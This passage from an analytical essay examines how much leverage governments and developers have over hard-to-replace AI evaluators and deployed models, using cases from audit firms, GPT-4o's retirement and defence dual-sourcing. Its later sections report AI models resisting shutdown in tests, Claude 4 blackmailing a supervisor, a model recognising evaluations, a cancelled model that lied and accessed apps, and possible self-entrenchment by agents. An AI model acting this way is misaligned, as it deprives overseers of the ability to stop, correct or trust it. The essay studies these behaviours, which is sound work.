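OpenAI kept METR, naming it among four assessors five weeks later. If Korbak is right about the reason, the company punished a replaceable employee for contact with an evaluator much harder to replace. Other employees might then say less to METR, which would weaken its reports without visibly changing its access. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI allow for this to some extent. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or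 Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

Governments have dealt for much longer with financial auditors they couldn't easily replace. In March 2002 the US Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen, one of five firms that audited nearly all large American companies, for shredding documents about its client Enron. Many clients left before the trial. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June, and by the end of August it had given up auditing public companies, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars convicted felons from that work. Most of the firm's 28,000 or so US employees had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty.

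In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) calculated that the four remaining large accounting firms audited 78 percent of American public companies, and that these clients accounted for 99 percent of public companies' sales.

After Arthur Andersen collapsed, the Justice Department had to decide in 2005 whether to risk losing another large accounting firm. KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax with shelters that generated at least $11 billion in false losses. Prosecutors filed a charge but agreed to drop it later if the firm met certain terms, an arrangement called deferred prosecution. KPMG paid $456 million, closed two of its tax practices and accepted an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even affect the national economy.

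His remark is good evidence that fear of another collapse influenced the settlement, but it wasn't the only influence. Since 1999, department guidelines had told prosecutors to consider harm to innocent people when charging any company, and they still indicted Andersen. KPMG had also admitted wrongdoing, which Andersen had not. The GAO's later work measured how much choice companies had, not whether prosecutors held back, so it doesn't settle the matter. In its 2008 survey, 82 percent of large companies said they had three or fewer auditors to choose from, partly because a firm that sells a company certain other services can't audit it. The GAO still saw no need for immediate action.

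KPMG gave in to prosecutors even though it was one of only four large audit firms. It stopped paying the legal fees of former partners who faced charges, and a federal judge later found that prosecutors had pressured it to do so. A firm that sees even a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed will give up a great deal to avoid it, so prosecutors could win large concessions with a threat they might well have been reluctant to carry out.

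A 2013 study by the lawyer Gabriel Markoff found no publicly traded company that had gone out of business because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. He concluded that prosecutors had drawn too broad a lesson from Andersen's collapse. The finding is less reassuring for auditors, who lose their right to work if convicted and have little to sell once clients stop trusting them.

Even a short suspension can put an audit firm out of business. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, for two months over its part in a fraud at the cosmetics maker Kanebo. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) found that about a quarter of its clients left. The firm closed the following year. Regulators elsewhere have used milder penalties. The SEC barred Ernst & Young from taking new public clients for six months in 2004, and Germany's audit regulator imposed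 a similar two-year ban on EY's German firm in 2023 after the collapse of the payments company Wirecard. Both firms could keep their existing clients, so the regulators didn't have to find those companies another auditor.

A government could likewise bar a careless AI evaluator from taking on new developers but let it finish its current work. That might still do more damage than intended, since an evaluator's verdicts are useful only if people trust them.

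### When certifiers run short

A shortage of testers can also weaken a government's threats against the companies that need testing, as the EU found with medical devices. Private organisations called notified bodies certify devices before manufacturers can sell them. One of these, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the quality system of a French company that turned out to be filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU responded with a 2017 law that set stricter rules for devices and notified bodies.

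There were about 80 bodies in the early 2010s, but by January 2023 the EU had approved only 36 under the new rules. Old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, but by October 2022 manufacturers had filed about 8,000 applications and received fewer than 2,000 new certificates. If the EU had kept to the deadline, hospitals could have lost devices they relied on. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided that manufacturers applied in time and their devices were safe.

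Scarcity wasn't the only cause, since many manufacturers had been slow to apply or had sent in incomplete files. But the EU couldn't easily punish the slow ones while the queue was holding up everyone else. A law requiring outside approval of frontier models could run into the same problem if it took effect before enough evaluators qualified. The pressure to relax the requirement would be weaker for models not yet in use.

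### More evaluators, or less choice among them

The obvious remedy is to train and fund more evaluators. A government could then drop a careless one, but a developer could also look for the most lenient. There is good evidence that this happens in other markets. In a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that credit ratings rose and became worse at predicting default as a third large agency, Fitch, took business from the other two.

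Competition does less harm if the company under test doesn't choose the tester. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tried this with pollution auditors at 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had a second team repeat some measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

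The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. It also relied on having enough auditors who could do the same simple job. Central appointment doesn't create auditors where they are scarce. In England a central body appoints auditors for most councils, yet only 1 percent of local bodies published audited accounts for 2022–23 on time.

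When only a few AI evaluators are trusted, it may be better to have several of them examine the same developer. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends this and calls on companies to let evaluators report where they disagree. A developer gains less from inviting a lenient evaluator if a strict one is publishing too. The letter also recommends that evaluators refuse any payment that depends on their findings and have funding that continues if a developer dislikes the results.

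Pooled payment would change little for METR or for Transluce's pilot, because neither takes a fee from the developer. The developer has leverage over them because it controls their access. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's central pool would be a public body with the right to send evaluators the developer hadn't picked. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose an outside supervisor with the power to stop a project, granted first by contract and later by law. That supervisor would also be hard to replace, so the government would need a way to punish bad work without shutting down all supervision.

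### Where accounting is a poor guide

Companies make standard claims in their accounts, and auditors check them against settled rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that AI developers don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She also argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. It is therefore harder to detect when an AI developer has shopped for a lenient evaluator. If one evaluator passes a model and another fails it, the first may be too lenient, or the two may simply have used different methods. Having more evaluators could help because they could try out competing methods, which matters less in accounting.

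The law also requires listed companies to have an audit and forbids misleading the auditor. AI evaluators mostly lack this legal backing. When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find another auditor, but a developer that lost its only evaluator could in most places carry on without one.

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research found that Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, but Argon also mentioned much more often that it might be under evaluation, which made Apollo less confident in the result. When a replacement evaluator reports better behaviour than its predecessor did, the model may have improved, the new test may be easier, or the model may have recognised the test. A government would need access to both evaluators' transcripts to tell which.

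## Deployed models that are costly to withdraw

An overseer may want one of a developer's models switched off but still be content to work with the developer. That can be hard because users are attached to the model, because organisations have built their work around it, or because the model acts in ways that make it needed. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o provides good evidence about attachment, since researchers collected tens of thousands of posts by people who protested. The evidence about organisations' dependence on models is mostly arguments, with a few measurements. Researchers have also tested whether models avoid shutdown, but those tests don't measure whether a model would make itself needed.

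### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it without warning. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users complained of a broken workflow and others felt they had lost a companion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some users announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. The next day, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and said it would watch usage when deciding how long to offer old models.

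OpenAI restored only limited access to GPT-4o. Users had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for every new chat. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from September, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave its newer models a warmer style.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers got seven more weeks to use it in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job. Developers could still call GPT-4o from their own software.

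Safety was part of the reason for GPT-4o's final retirement. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. Doctors had linked it to psychotic delusions. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the model caused these harms.

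Safety was less clearly the motive in August, when OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an upgrade, so the company may have given up a tidier product range rather than a safety measure. By late October, though, Sam Altman was saying publicly that GPT-4o harmed some users, and he still promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

### Who protested, and why

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted them into ten overlapping categories. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent did both. Most posts fitted none of the categories.

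Having no choice seems to have led some people to demand rights rather than just complain. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half also claimed a right to choose or be consulted, compared with 15 percent of the other posts. Lai considers this only suggestive because the sample of 31 posts is small.

Few of the posts in Lai's sample discussed moving to another company's model. One user, who had a ChatGPT persona called Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A rival model is no substitute for somebody who feels that way, however well it performs on tests.

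Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a relationship, 28 percent said that nothing else was equivalent, and 11 percent mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. Only 2.3 percent of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. Wu has not finished checking the classification. So far, one person has recoded 200 posts, and only for the reasons given. Still, Lai's team, working by hand, also found that attachment was prominent.

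Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 700 million a week in August 2025. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. The studies explain why the protesters objected, but OpenAI would need its own cancellation records to know how many customers it risked losing.

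*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research about companion apps to interpret the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. OpenAI loses as much revenue when a grieving user cancels as when a disappointed professional does. But a more capable model might satisfy the professional, while the grieving user may want the same personality back.

### What six months of delay changed

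The protesters kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another 190 days but couldn't prevent its retirement in February. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, but this louder second protest failed. The volume of protest was therefore a poor guide to the protesters' leverage.

By then OpenAI had much less to lose by withdrawing the model. To Vima estimates that 0.1 percent of users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. If 500,000 subscribers paying $20 a month all cancelled, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, which is a small sum for a company of its size. Many of those subscribers would probably have stayed. The lawsuits had also made the model more expensive to keep.

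The 0.1 percent figure understates demand for GPT-4o because it is a share of all users, including those who couldn't choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. OpenAI had also made the model harder to find and sent some conversations to other models, so it helped cause the low usage it cited as a reason for retiring GPT-4o.

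An overseer could reduce dependence on a model before withdrawing it by closing it to new users and improving the replacement in the ways that existing users care about. But any harm from the model would continue in the meantime. The Human Line Project, a support group, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. The list can't show how many people an earlier withdrawal would have spared, since some might have developed delusions while using another model.

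Some withdrawals meet less resistance. Anthropic shut off several older Claude models in the summer of 2025, two months after announcing the shutdown. About 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco, but Anthropic did not reverse its decision. Longer notice may have reduced the resistance, but Claude also had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

### Work that depends on a model

An organisation can have the legal right to stop a system and physical access to the machines, and still find it very hard to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this happens when important work depends on the system and has no workable alternative. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. For example, a bank might switch off a model that scores loan applications, but other software may already have acted on its scores, and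 applicants will still expect answers the next morning. A backup would help only if it didn't have the same fault as the original model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could grow. Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that don't, so the others have to follow. Business then moves at a speed that people can match only by using more AI, and they gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, people would lose their livelihoods if the AI were switched off. Each step seems sensible when it is taken because it saves time or money.

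Hendrycks and his co-authors compare reliance on AI to reliance on a power grid, which a country can't shut off without immense costs. The comparison suits AI as a whole better than any one model. A town usually has only one grid, but a company that has to stop using a model can often buy a similar one from somebody else. The comparison fits better if every available model has the same dangerous flaw, because the only alternative is then to work without AI.

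These are arguments about what could happen, and neither paper measures how much a stoppage would cost. The executives in Zapier's survey who expected to lose a key business function overnight were also making predictions. Some better evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority took action against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and OpenAI blocked access from the country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub records to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first study, the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block also rose, so some programmers may have recovered by going back to ChatGPT.

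Their later study, of more than 36,000 programmers, found mixed effects. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. OpenAI restored the service after four weeks, after adding privacy information and age checks that the authority wanted. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few organisations could have built much around it. The same suspension would probably be much more disruptive today.

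Some evidence also suggests that people lose skills after they start using AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes at the centres might explain some of the fall. But if the effect is real, a hospital that withdraws such a system can't simply return to its earlier performance. In the bargaining formula, W (the value of the alternative) falls the longer the incumbent stays.

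Outage records and drills could help measure this dependence. For example, a hospital could switch off a model for a day every few months and record the backlog, the mistakes and how many staff could still do the work. Records of unplanned outages would overstate the disruption from a planned withdrawal of the same length, because nobody has prepared for the outage. But a short outage may reveal little about losing the model for months, because staff can postpone a few hours' work and catch up later.

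### When the developer is the overseer

A developer can withdraw its own model without anyone's permission. But it may tolerate a larger breach than a regulator would, because it collects the revenue from attached users and dependent customers while much of the harm may fall on other people.

OpenAI was stricter in September 2026, when it abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Internal tests had raised doubts about whether it would stay within authorised limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News (2026).

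OpenAI could probably shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it had another new model to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and two more GPT-6 models the week before. OpenAI gave up an improvement but kept its existing sales, and no customer had come to depend on the cancelled model. This explanation is inferred from the release dates. OpenAI said it cancelled the model for safety reasons.

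OpenAI still made a real sacrifice, because it had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. It had also accepted a more serious delay in August, when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test. That incident may explain OpenAI's caution in September better than its product range does.

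An earlier episode also fits the inference. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that users mocked it, and OpenAI went back to the March version. A replacement was available, and people had hardly had time to grow attached to the update. A developer's response would be more revealing if its only competitive model failed an alignment test, or if the model that failed was already running in thousands of companies. Cancelling a launch also doesn't necessarily stop a developer's own staff from using the model, so it may not remove the internal risks that Apollo Research warned about.

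### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights, or trained parameters, of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company existed. A developer that keeps the weights can restore a model it withdrew by mistake, which limits the loss. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a test has wrongly identified a model as dangerous, and that the developer would lose 100 units of value if it withdrew a harmless model permanently but 25 if it restored the model after three months. Keeping the weights lowers the expected loss from a mistake from 20 to 5, so the developer can act on weaker evidence.

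If a withdrawal can be reversed, protesters also have something to ask for. OpenAI could offer to bring back GPT-4o a day after withdrawing it because it still had the model. If it had deleted the weights, the protest would have been pointless. Schelling argued for giving up the freedom to back down for this reason. A developer that wants protection from both mistakes and pressure could keep the weights but require an outside body to approve any return to service.

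Preserving a model's weights does little for customers whose work stopped when the model was withdrawn, because somebody still has to provide the servers and staff to run it. Anthropic promised only to preserve its models, not to keep them all available. Whoever stores the weights also has to keep them secure, since a thief could run a model that the developer had withdrawn as dangerous.

In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. The company hoped the promise would also make this less likely, since retirement would no longer mean deletion.

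### Resisting a stop and making it expensive

Some models have avoided shutdown in tests, though the results depend heavily on the instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered further problems 88 to 95 percent of the time.

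Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. In a replication by Google DeepMind researchers, the behaviour disappeared in all three models tested once the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the researchers gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model. Much of the original behaviour therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions about whether to finish the task.

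These results have little bearing on leverage. A model that gets around a shutdown script is harder to stop, but that doesn't leave the overseer any worse off once it is stopped. An overseer with a good substitute could cut the power and lose almost nothing. Stopping a model that obeys every shutdown request can still do serious harm if a hospital has no other way to read its scans.

Thorstad also discusses a test that comes closer to leverage. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail gives only the person with the secret a reason to keep the model running, so a colleague with nothing to hide could still shut it down. Losing a system that does essential work, by contrast, would harm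 the whole organisation.

A coding agent trying to make itself needed might leave its work undocumented or steer its employer away from compatible tools, much as the managers Shleifer and Vishny describe invest in businesses that only they can run well. To test for this, researchers could give many copies of an agent the same long maintenance job and tell half of them that another model will take over. They could then measure how long the other model takes to learn the software each copy maintained. If it takes longer when the copies expected to be replaced, that would be evidence of deliberate entrenchment.

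A model can also become hard to withdraw without aiming to. According to To Vima, OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between slightly different answers, and people liked answers that affirmed them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can influence users to oppose its retirement. The overseer faces the same resistance whether or not the model intended it, but the remedies differ. If attachment is a by-product of training, the developer can change what the training rewards. If an agent is deliberately entrenching itself, the overseer also has to check its work for signs of this and can't rely on the agent's account of what it has built.

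## Fallback options: what restores the threat and what it costs

An overseer can make a threat to replace its supplier more believable by preparing a substitute before any dispute starts. By the time the supplier refuses a demand, the overseer has already paid for the preparation, so it only has to consider the remaining cost of switching.

### What a standby is worth if nobody uses it

Suppose a tax agency uses an AI model to answer letters. The service is worth $20 million a year, and the best substitute would be worth $18 million. The agency needs the service for three more years. Switching suddenly would cost $15 million, mostly because letters would pile up while the substitute went through security review. The agency wants the vendor to keep complete records of what the model does, but the vendor refuses, which does $5 million of harm a year.

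The tolerated breach is $7 million a year, which is $2 million for the performance gap plus $5 million, a third of the $15 million. So the agency puts up with the refusal and gets $45 million of value over the three years.

Suppose the agency had already put the substitute through review and kept it ready, at a cost of $5.5 million over the three years. Moving would then cost only another $3 million, and the breach it would tolerate falls to $3 million a year. The threat is now credible, so a vendor that wants to keep the contract complies. The agency gets $60 million minus the $5.5 million, or $54.5 million. That is $9.5 million more than it would have had without the standby, even though it never used it.

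If the vendor would have complied anyway, the agency has wasted $5.5 million. Preparation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a refusal without it is above about 37 percent. That threshold is lower if the standby would also be useful in an outage.

The standby is worth much less if the vendor can partly comply. The vendor could keep just enough records to reduce the harm to $3 million a year. The agency would then save $2 million a year, or $6 million in all, which barely covers the cost of the standby.

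*Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* (2023) gives a similar example from energy. A company can buy gas through a pipeline or have it shipped as a liquid. If both routes existed and the gas cost the same, the company would never use the ships. But the pipeline supplier has a strong incentive to promise low prices before the pipeline is built and raise them afterwards. A terminal for the ships could therefore pay for itself by keeping the price of pipeline gas low, even if no ship ever used it.

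*Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* points out that an incumbent that expects competition to lower its later profits will take this into account early in the relationship. For example, it might ask for a higher price at the start.

### The Air Force pays for a second engine

In the late 1970s Pratt & Whitney made the only engine for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engine was powerful but wore out quickly, and it could stall in flight, forcing the pilot to shut it down and restart it. Camm (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, reports that the company and the Air Force couldn't agree on who should pay for the repairs. Drewes (1987), in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, quotes a congressman's summary of Pratt's attitude: "Like it or lump it. You got no place to go anyhow." Pratt had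 a case in the dispute over repairs, since the original contract hadn't specified how durable the engine should be.

General Electric (GE) had been using its own money to adapt an engine it had developed for the B-1 bomber. Air Force leaders liked the idea of an alternative but refused to take money from other programmes until strikes at Pratt's subcontractors showed how vulnerable they were. In 1979 the Air Force took control of $33 million that the Navy had left unspent. It put about 90 percent of the money into GE's work and gave the rest to Pratt to develop a more powerful version of its own engine. According to Drewes, officials wanted only a proven standby, and nobody seriously planned to make the companies compete. The sum was small because about $700 million had already been spent on developing the bomber engine.

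Harry Gray, who ran Pratt's parent company, United Technologies, thought the Air Force had promised to drop the GE engine if Pratt fixed its own. Pratt made progress, but the Air Force carried on with the GE engine. Gray's resentment may explain some of the company's fierce lobbying in Congress. An overseer that prepares a standby to put pressure on a supplier should therefore make clear to the supplier whether compliance will end the preparation.

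In December 1982, as the Air Force prepared to hold a competition, Pratt offered almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price with warranties. Drewes writes that the company had refused such terms in 1977 and 1978. This large concession came nearly four years after the GE contract, in the same year the Air Force began full development of GE's engine. The timing fits the theory that an alternative has little effect on a deal until the buyer is willing to use it. The Air Force turned the offer down because it expected to get a better deal through competition.

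In its first split order, in February 1984, the Air Force bought 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt. Pratt had tried to prevent a split by charging far more for its warranty if it got less than the whole order. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that the two companies' offers were comparable for the whole order, but GE's was better for a split one. Pratt almost got nothing, and officials had to persuade the defense secretary and the Air Force secretary that giving it a share would keep the competition going.

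The new engines could run for at least 4,000 cycles between overhauls of their hottest parts, up from 1,800, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) put the saving in the first four years at about 21 percent of the cost of buying and running the engines. That figure compares the results with an earlier forecast, so it includes any error in that forecast.

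Camm concludes that the Air Force could credibly threaten either company with a smaller share of future orders, which made both more responsive and reduced what the Air Force had to spend on checking their work. He also credits experienced managers and the low technical risk of adapting existing engines. A government starting without a partly developed substitute would have needed more money and time. Even the Air Force, which had one, didn't get the new engines into service until 1986.

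### When a second supplier costs more than it saves

Boger, Greer and Liao (1989), in *Competition in Defense Acquisition*, looked at seven American weapons that had two suppliers. They compared how busy the aerospace industry was at the time with estimates of how much the government saved or lost by buying from two suppliers instead of one.

| Weapon | Saving from competition | Industry capacity in use |
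|---|---|---|
| TOW missile | 26.0% | 63.5% |
| Rockeye bomb | 25.5% | 70.9% |
| Bullpup missile | 18.7% | 76.2% |
| Shillelagh missile | −4.7% | 87.0% |
| Sparrow missile | −25.0% | 81.6% |
| Mark 46 torpedo | −30.9% | 91.6% |
| Sidewinder missile | −71.3% | 82.3% |

The government saved money only when factories had plenty of spare capacity. A company with a full order book has little reason to bid low. The government also had to guarantee the higher bidder enough work to keep its factory open, and both bidders could charge a lot for that guaranteed share. Boger and colleagues describe one contractor whose prices rose in its second year of competition, even after adjusting for inflation. Seven weapons are too few to rule out other explanations, but the point about capacity seems relevant to AI. A developer that can't get enough chips for its existing customers won't offer much of a discount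 to become a backup supplier.

*A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (Falk, 1990) examined four missile programmes, all of which lost money by having two suppliers. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon, 2000) followed 14 missile systems for an average of 12.5 years each and had more favourable results. A second supplier made no significant difference to the cost of simple missiles. For complex ones, competition helped manufacturers learn to cut costs faster, but each factory made fewer missiles and lost economies of scale. The average complex missile became cheaper by the seventh year of having two suppliers. Lyon left open whether the saving covered the cost of teaching the second company to make the missile.

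Simple comparisons of programmes can also be misleading because the government doesn't choose at random which ones get a second supplier. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that the government was more likely to add one after quality problems. If troubled programmes are also expensive, adding a second supplier will appear to raise costs even if it doesn't. After correcting for this selection, Lyon found that two suppliers reduced costs significantly.

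A government can also pay for most of a second source and then cancel it. Congress had provided about $2.5 billion for a second engine for the F-35 fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, and finishing it would have taken about $900 million more. The programme ended in 2011, before the engine entered service. GAO had estimated that competition would pay for itself if it cut costs by 10.3 to 12.3 percent. The Pentagon's cost analysts put the break-even point at 25 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009). GAO also criticised the Pentagon's first decision to cancel the engine because it counted money already spent. The Pentagon should have compared the benefits of a second engine with only the cost of finishing and using it.

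These studies mostly measure price. An overseer that wants leverage might accept a second supplier that raises its costs a little, as the tax agency paid for a standby it didn't use. *Back to the Future*, by Letts, McGinn and Beutel, advises the Pentagon to put resilience ahead of immediate savings when it chooses second sources. An overseer that does this should still know how much extra it is paying.

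### Why a supplier might invite a rival in

A supplier can sometimes gain by making itself easier to replace. Suppose a customer must spend 30 to connect a product that will then be worth 50 to it. Once the customer has spent the 30, a sole supplier can charge nearly 50. A customer that foresees this won't connect the product. If the supplier licenses a rival and competition holds the price down to 15, the customer gains 5, so it signs up. The supplier has to share the market with its rival, but it earns more than it would have alone.

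*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a monopolist can profit by committing to later competition in this way when setup costs are large. If setup costs are small, it can usually earn as much without the commitment. An introductory discount might then be enough to win customers.

Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, gives another reason to license competitors. Buyers can write a price into a contract, but they often can't specify everything they mean by quality, so a sole supplier could promise good quality and then cut corners. If it licenses competitors, every supplier has to keep quality up to win orders, so buyers can believe the promise and demand rises.

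Shepard's model draws partly on the semiconductor industry, which also shows how such a promise can lapse. IBM wanted a second source for the Intel processors in its personal computers, and in 1982 Intel made an agreement with a smaller chipmaker, AMD. Once IBM-compatible computers had become the standard, Intel declined to give AMD the design of its 386 processor. AMD didn't sell its own version until 1991.

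Publishing a model's weights is a commitment that is much harder for an AI developer to take back. Any hosting company can run the published model, even if the developer keeps the next one private. Selling a closed model through several cloud companies is a weaker commitment, because the customer can change cloud provider but one developer still sets the terms of use.

A buyer can also use a contract to make a poor alternative more threatening. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, study a government that doesn't know a weapon developer's true costs. In the cheapest contracts that get the developer to reveal them, the government credibly commits to dropping the new system if its costs turn out high and buying an older alternative that costs even more. The developer then has a reason not to exaggerate its costs, because doing so could lose it the sale.

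### Fallbacks for AI

In the bargaining formula, a fallback can raise W, the value of the substitute, or reduce S, the cost of switching to it. Some of the options below also protect the overseer if the supplier leaves first.

#### Several live models

An agency can split its work between two vendors' models and use both every day. This reduces S because staff have already connected, approved and tested both models. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, similarly says that a second defence contractor that already knows the programme can take over quickly. The agency pays for two sets of prompts and tests, and may lose a volume discount.

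The arrangement gives little leverage if the second model does only the easy work, because the agency would still have to test it on the hard work before leaving. The other vendor also needs enough computing capacity to take on all the work. The two models may also share a weakness. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Models from two developers could also fail together if they run on the same cloud provider.

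#### A common interface and switching drills

A common interface also reduces S and costs little to set up. Bright and colleagues recommend interfaces and file formats that don't depend on a vendor. They argue that the Pentagon already proved the approach in 2023, in military experiments that connected data from different systems through a neutral layer. But moving data between systems is easier than replacing the model that interprets it. The Pentagon took almost eight months to remove Claude, even with this experience.

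Regular drills show whether the standby works. The tax agency's untested standby might have a 50 percent chance of failing, and a failure would leave the agency paying the full $15 million for a sudden move. The expected cost of moving is then $9 million, and the breach the agency would tolerate rises from $3 million to $5 million a year. That equals the harm from the vendor's refusal, so the threat to move no longer deters the vendor.

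It is reasonable to doubt that an untested fallback will work. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, the code-hosting site, accidentally deleted a live database, and the company discovered that none of its five backup methods was working reliably. A useful AI drill would send real work to the fallback for a day or more and record the mistakes, the delays and the time it took to switch. The drill would take staff time and cause some errors, so an agency could begin with work that people already check.

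#### Open-weight models run in-house

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has a substitute that no developer can withdraw. The model may be free, but the agency must pay for updates, staff and expensive servers, which cost almost as much when idle as when busy.

The main weakness is usually W. Suppose the tax agency's open-weight standby is worth $14 million a year and the incumbent $20 million. Even if moving costs only $3 million, the tolerated breach is $7 million a year, the same as with no standby. The standby would still help if the vendor cut the agency off. Open-weight models are most useful as a threat in work they already do nearly as well as closed ones.

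#### A government-built model

A government that trains its own model has complete control over the terms of use. Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. The Netherlands budgeted €13.5 million for a national model called GPT-NL. Such projects build expertise and can serve languages that companies neglect.

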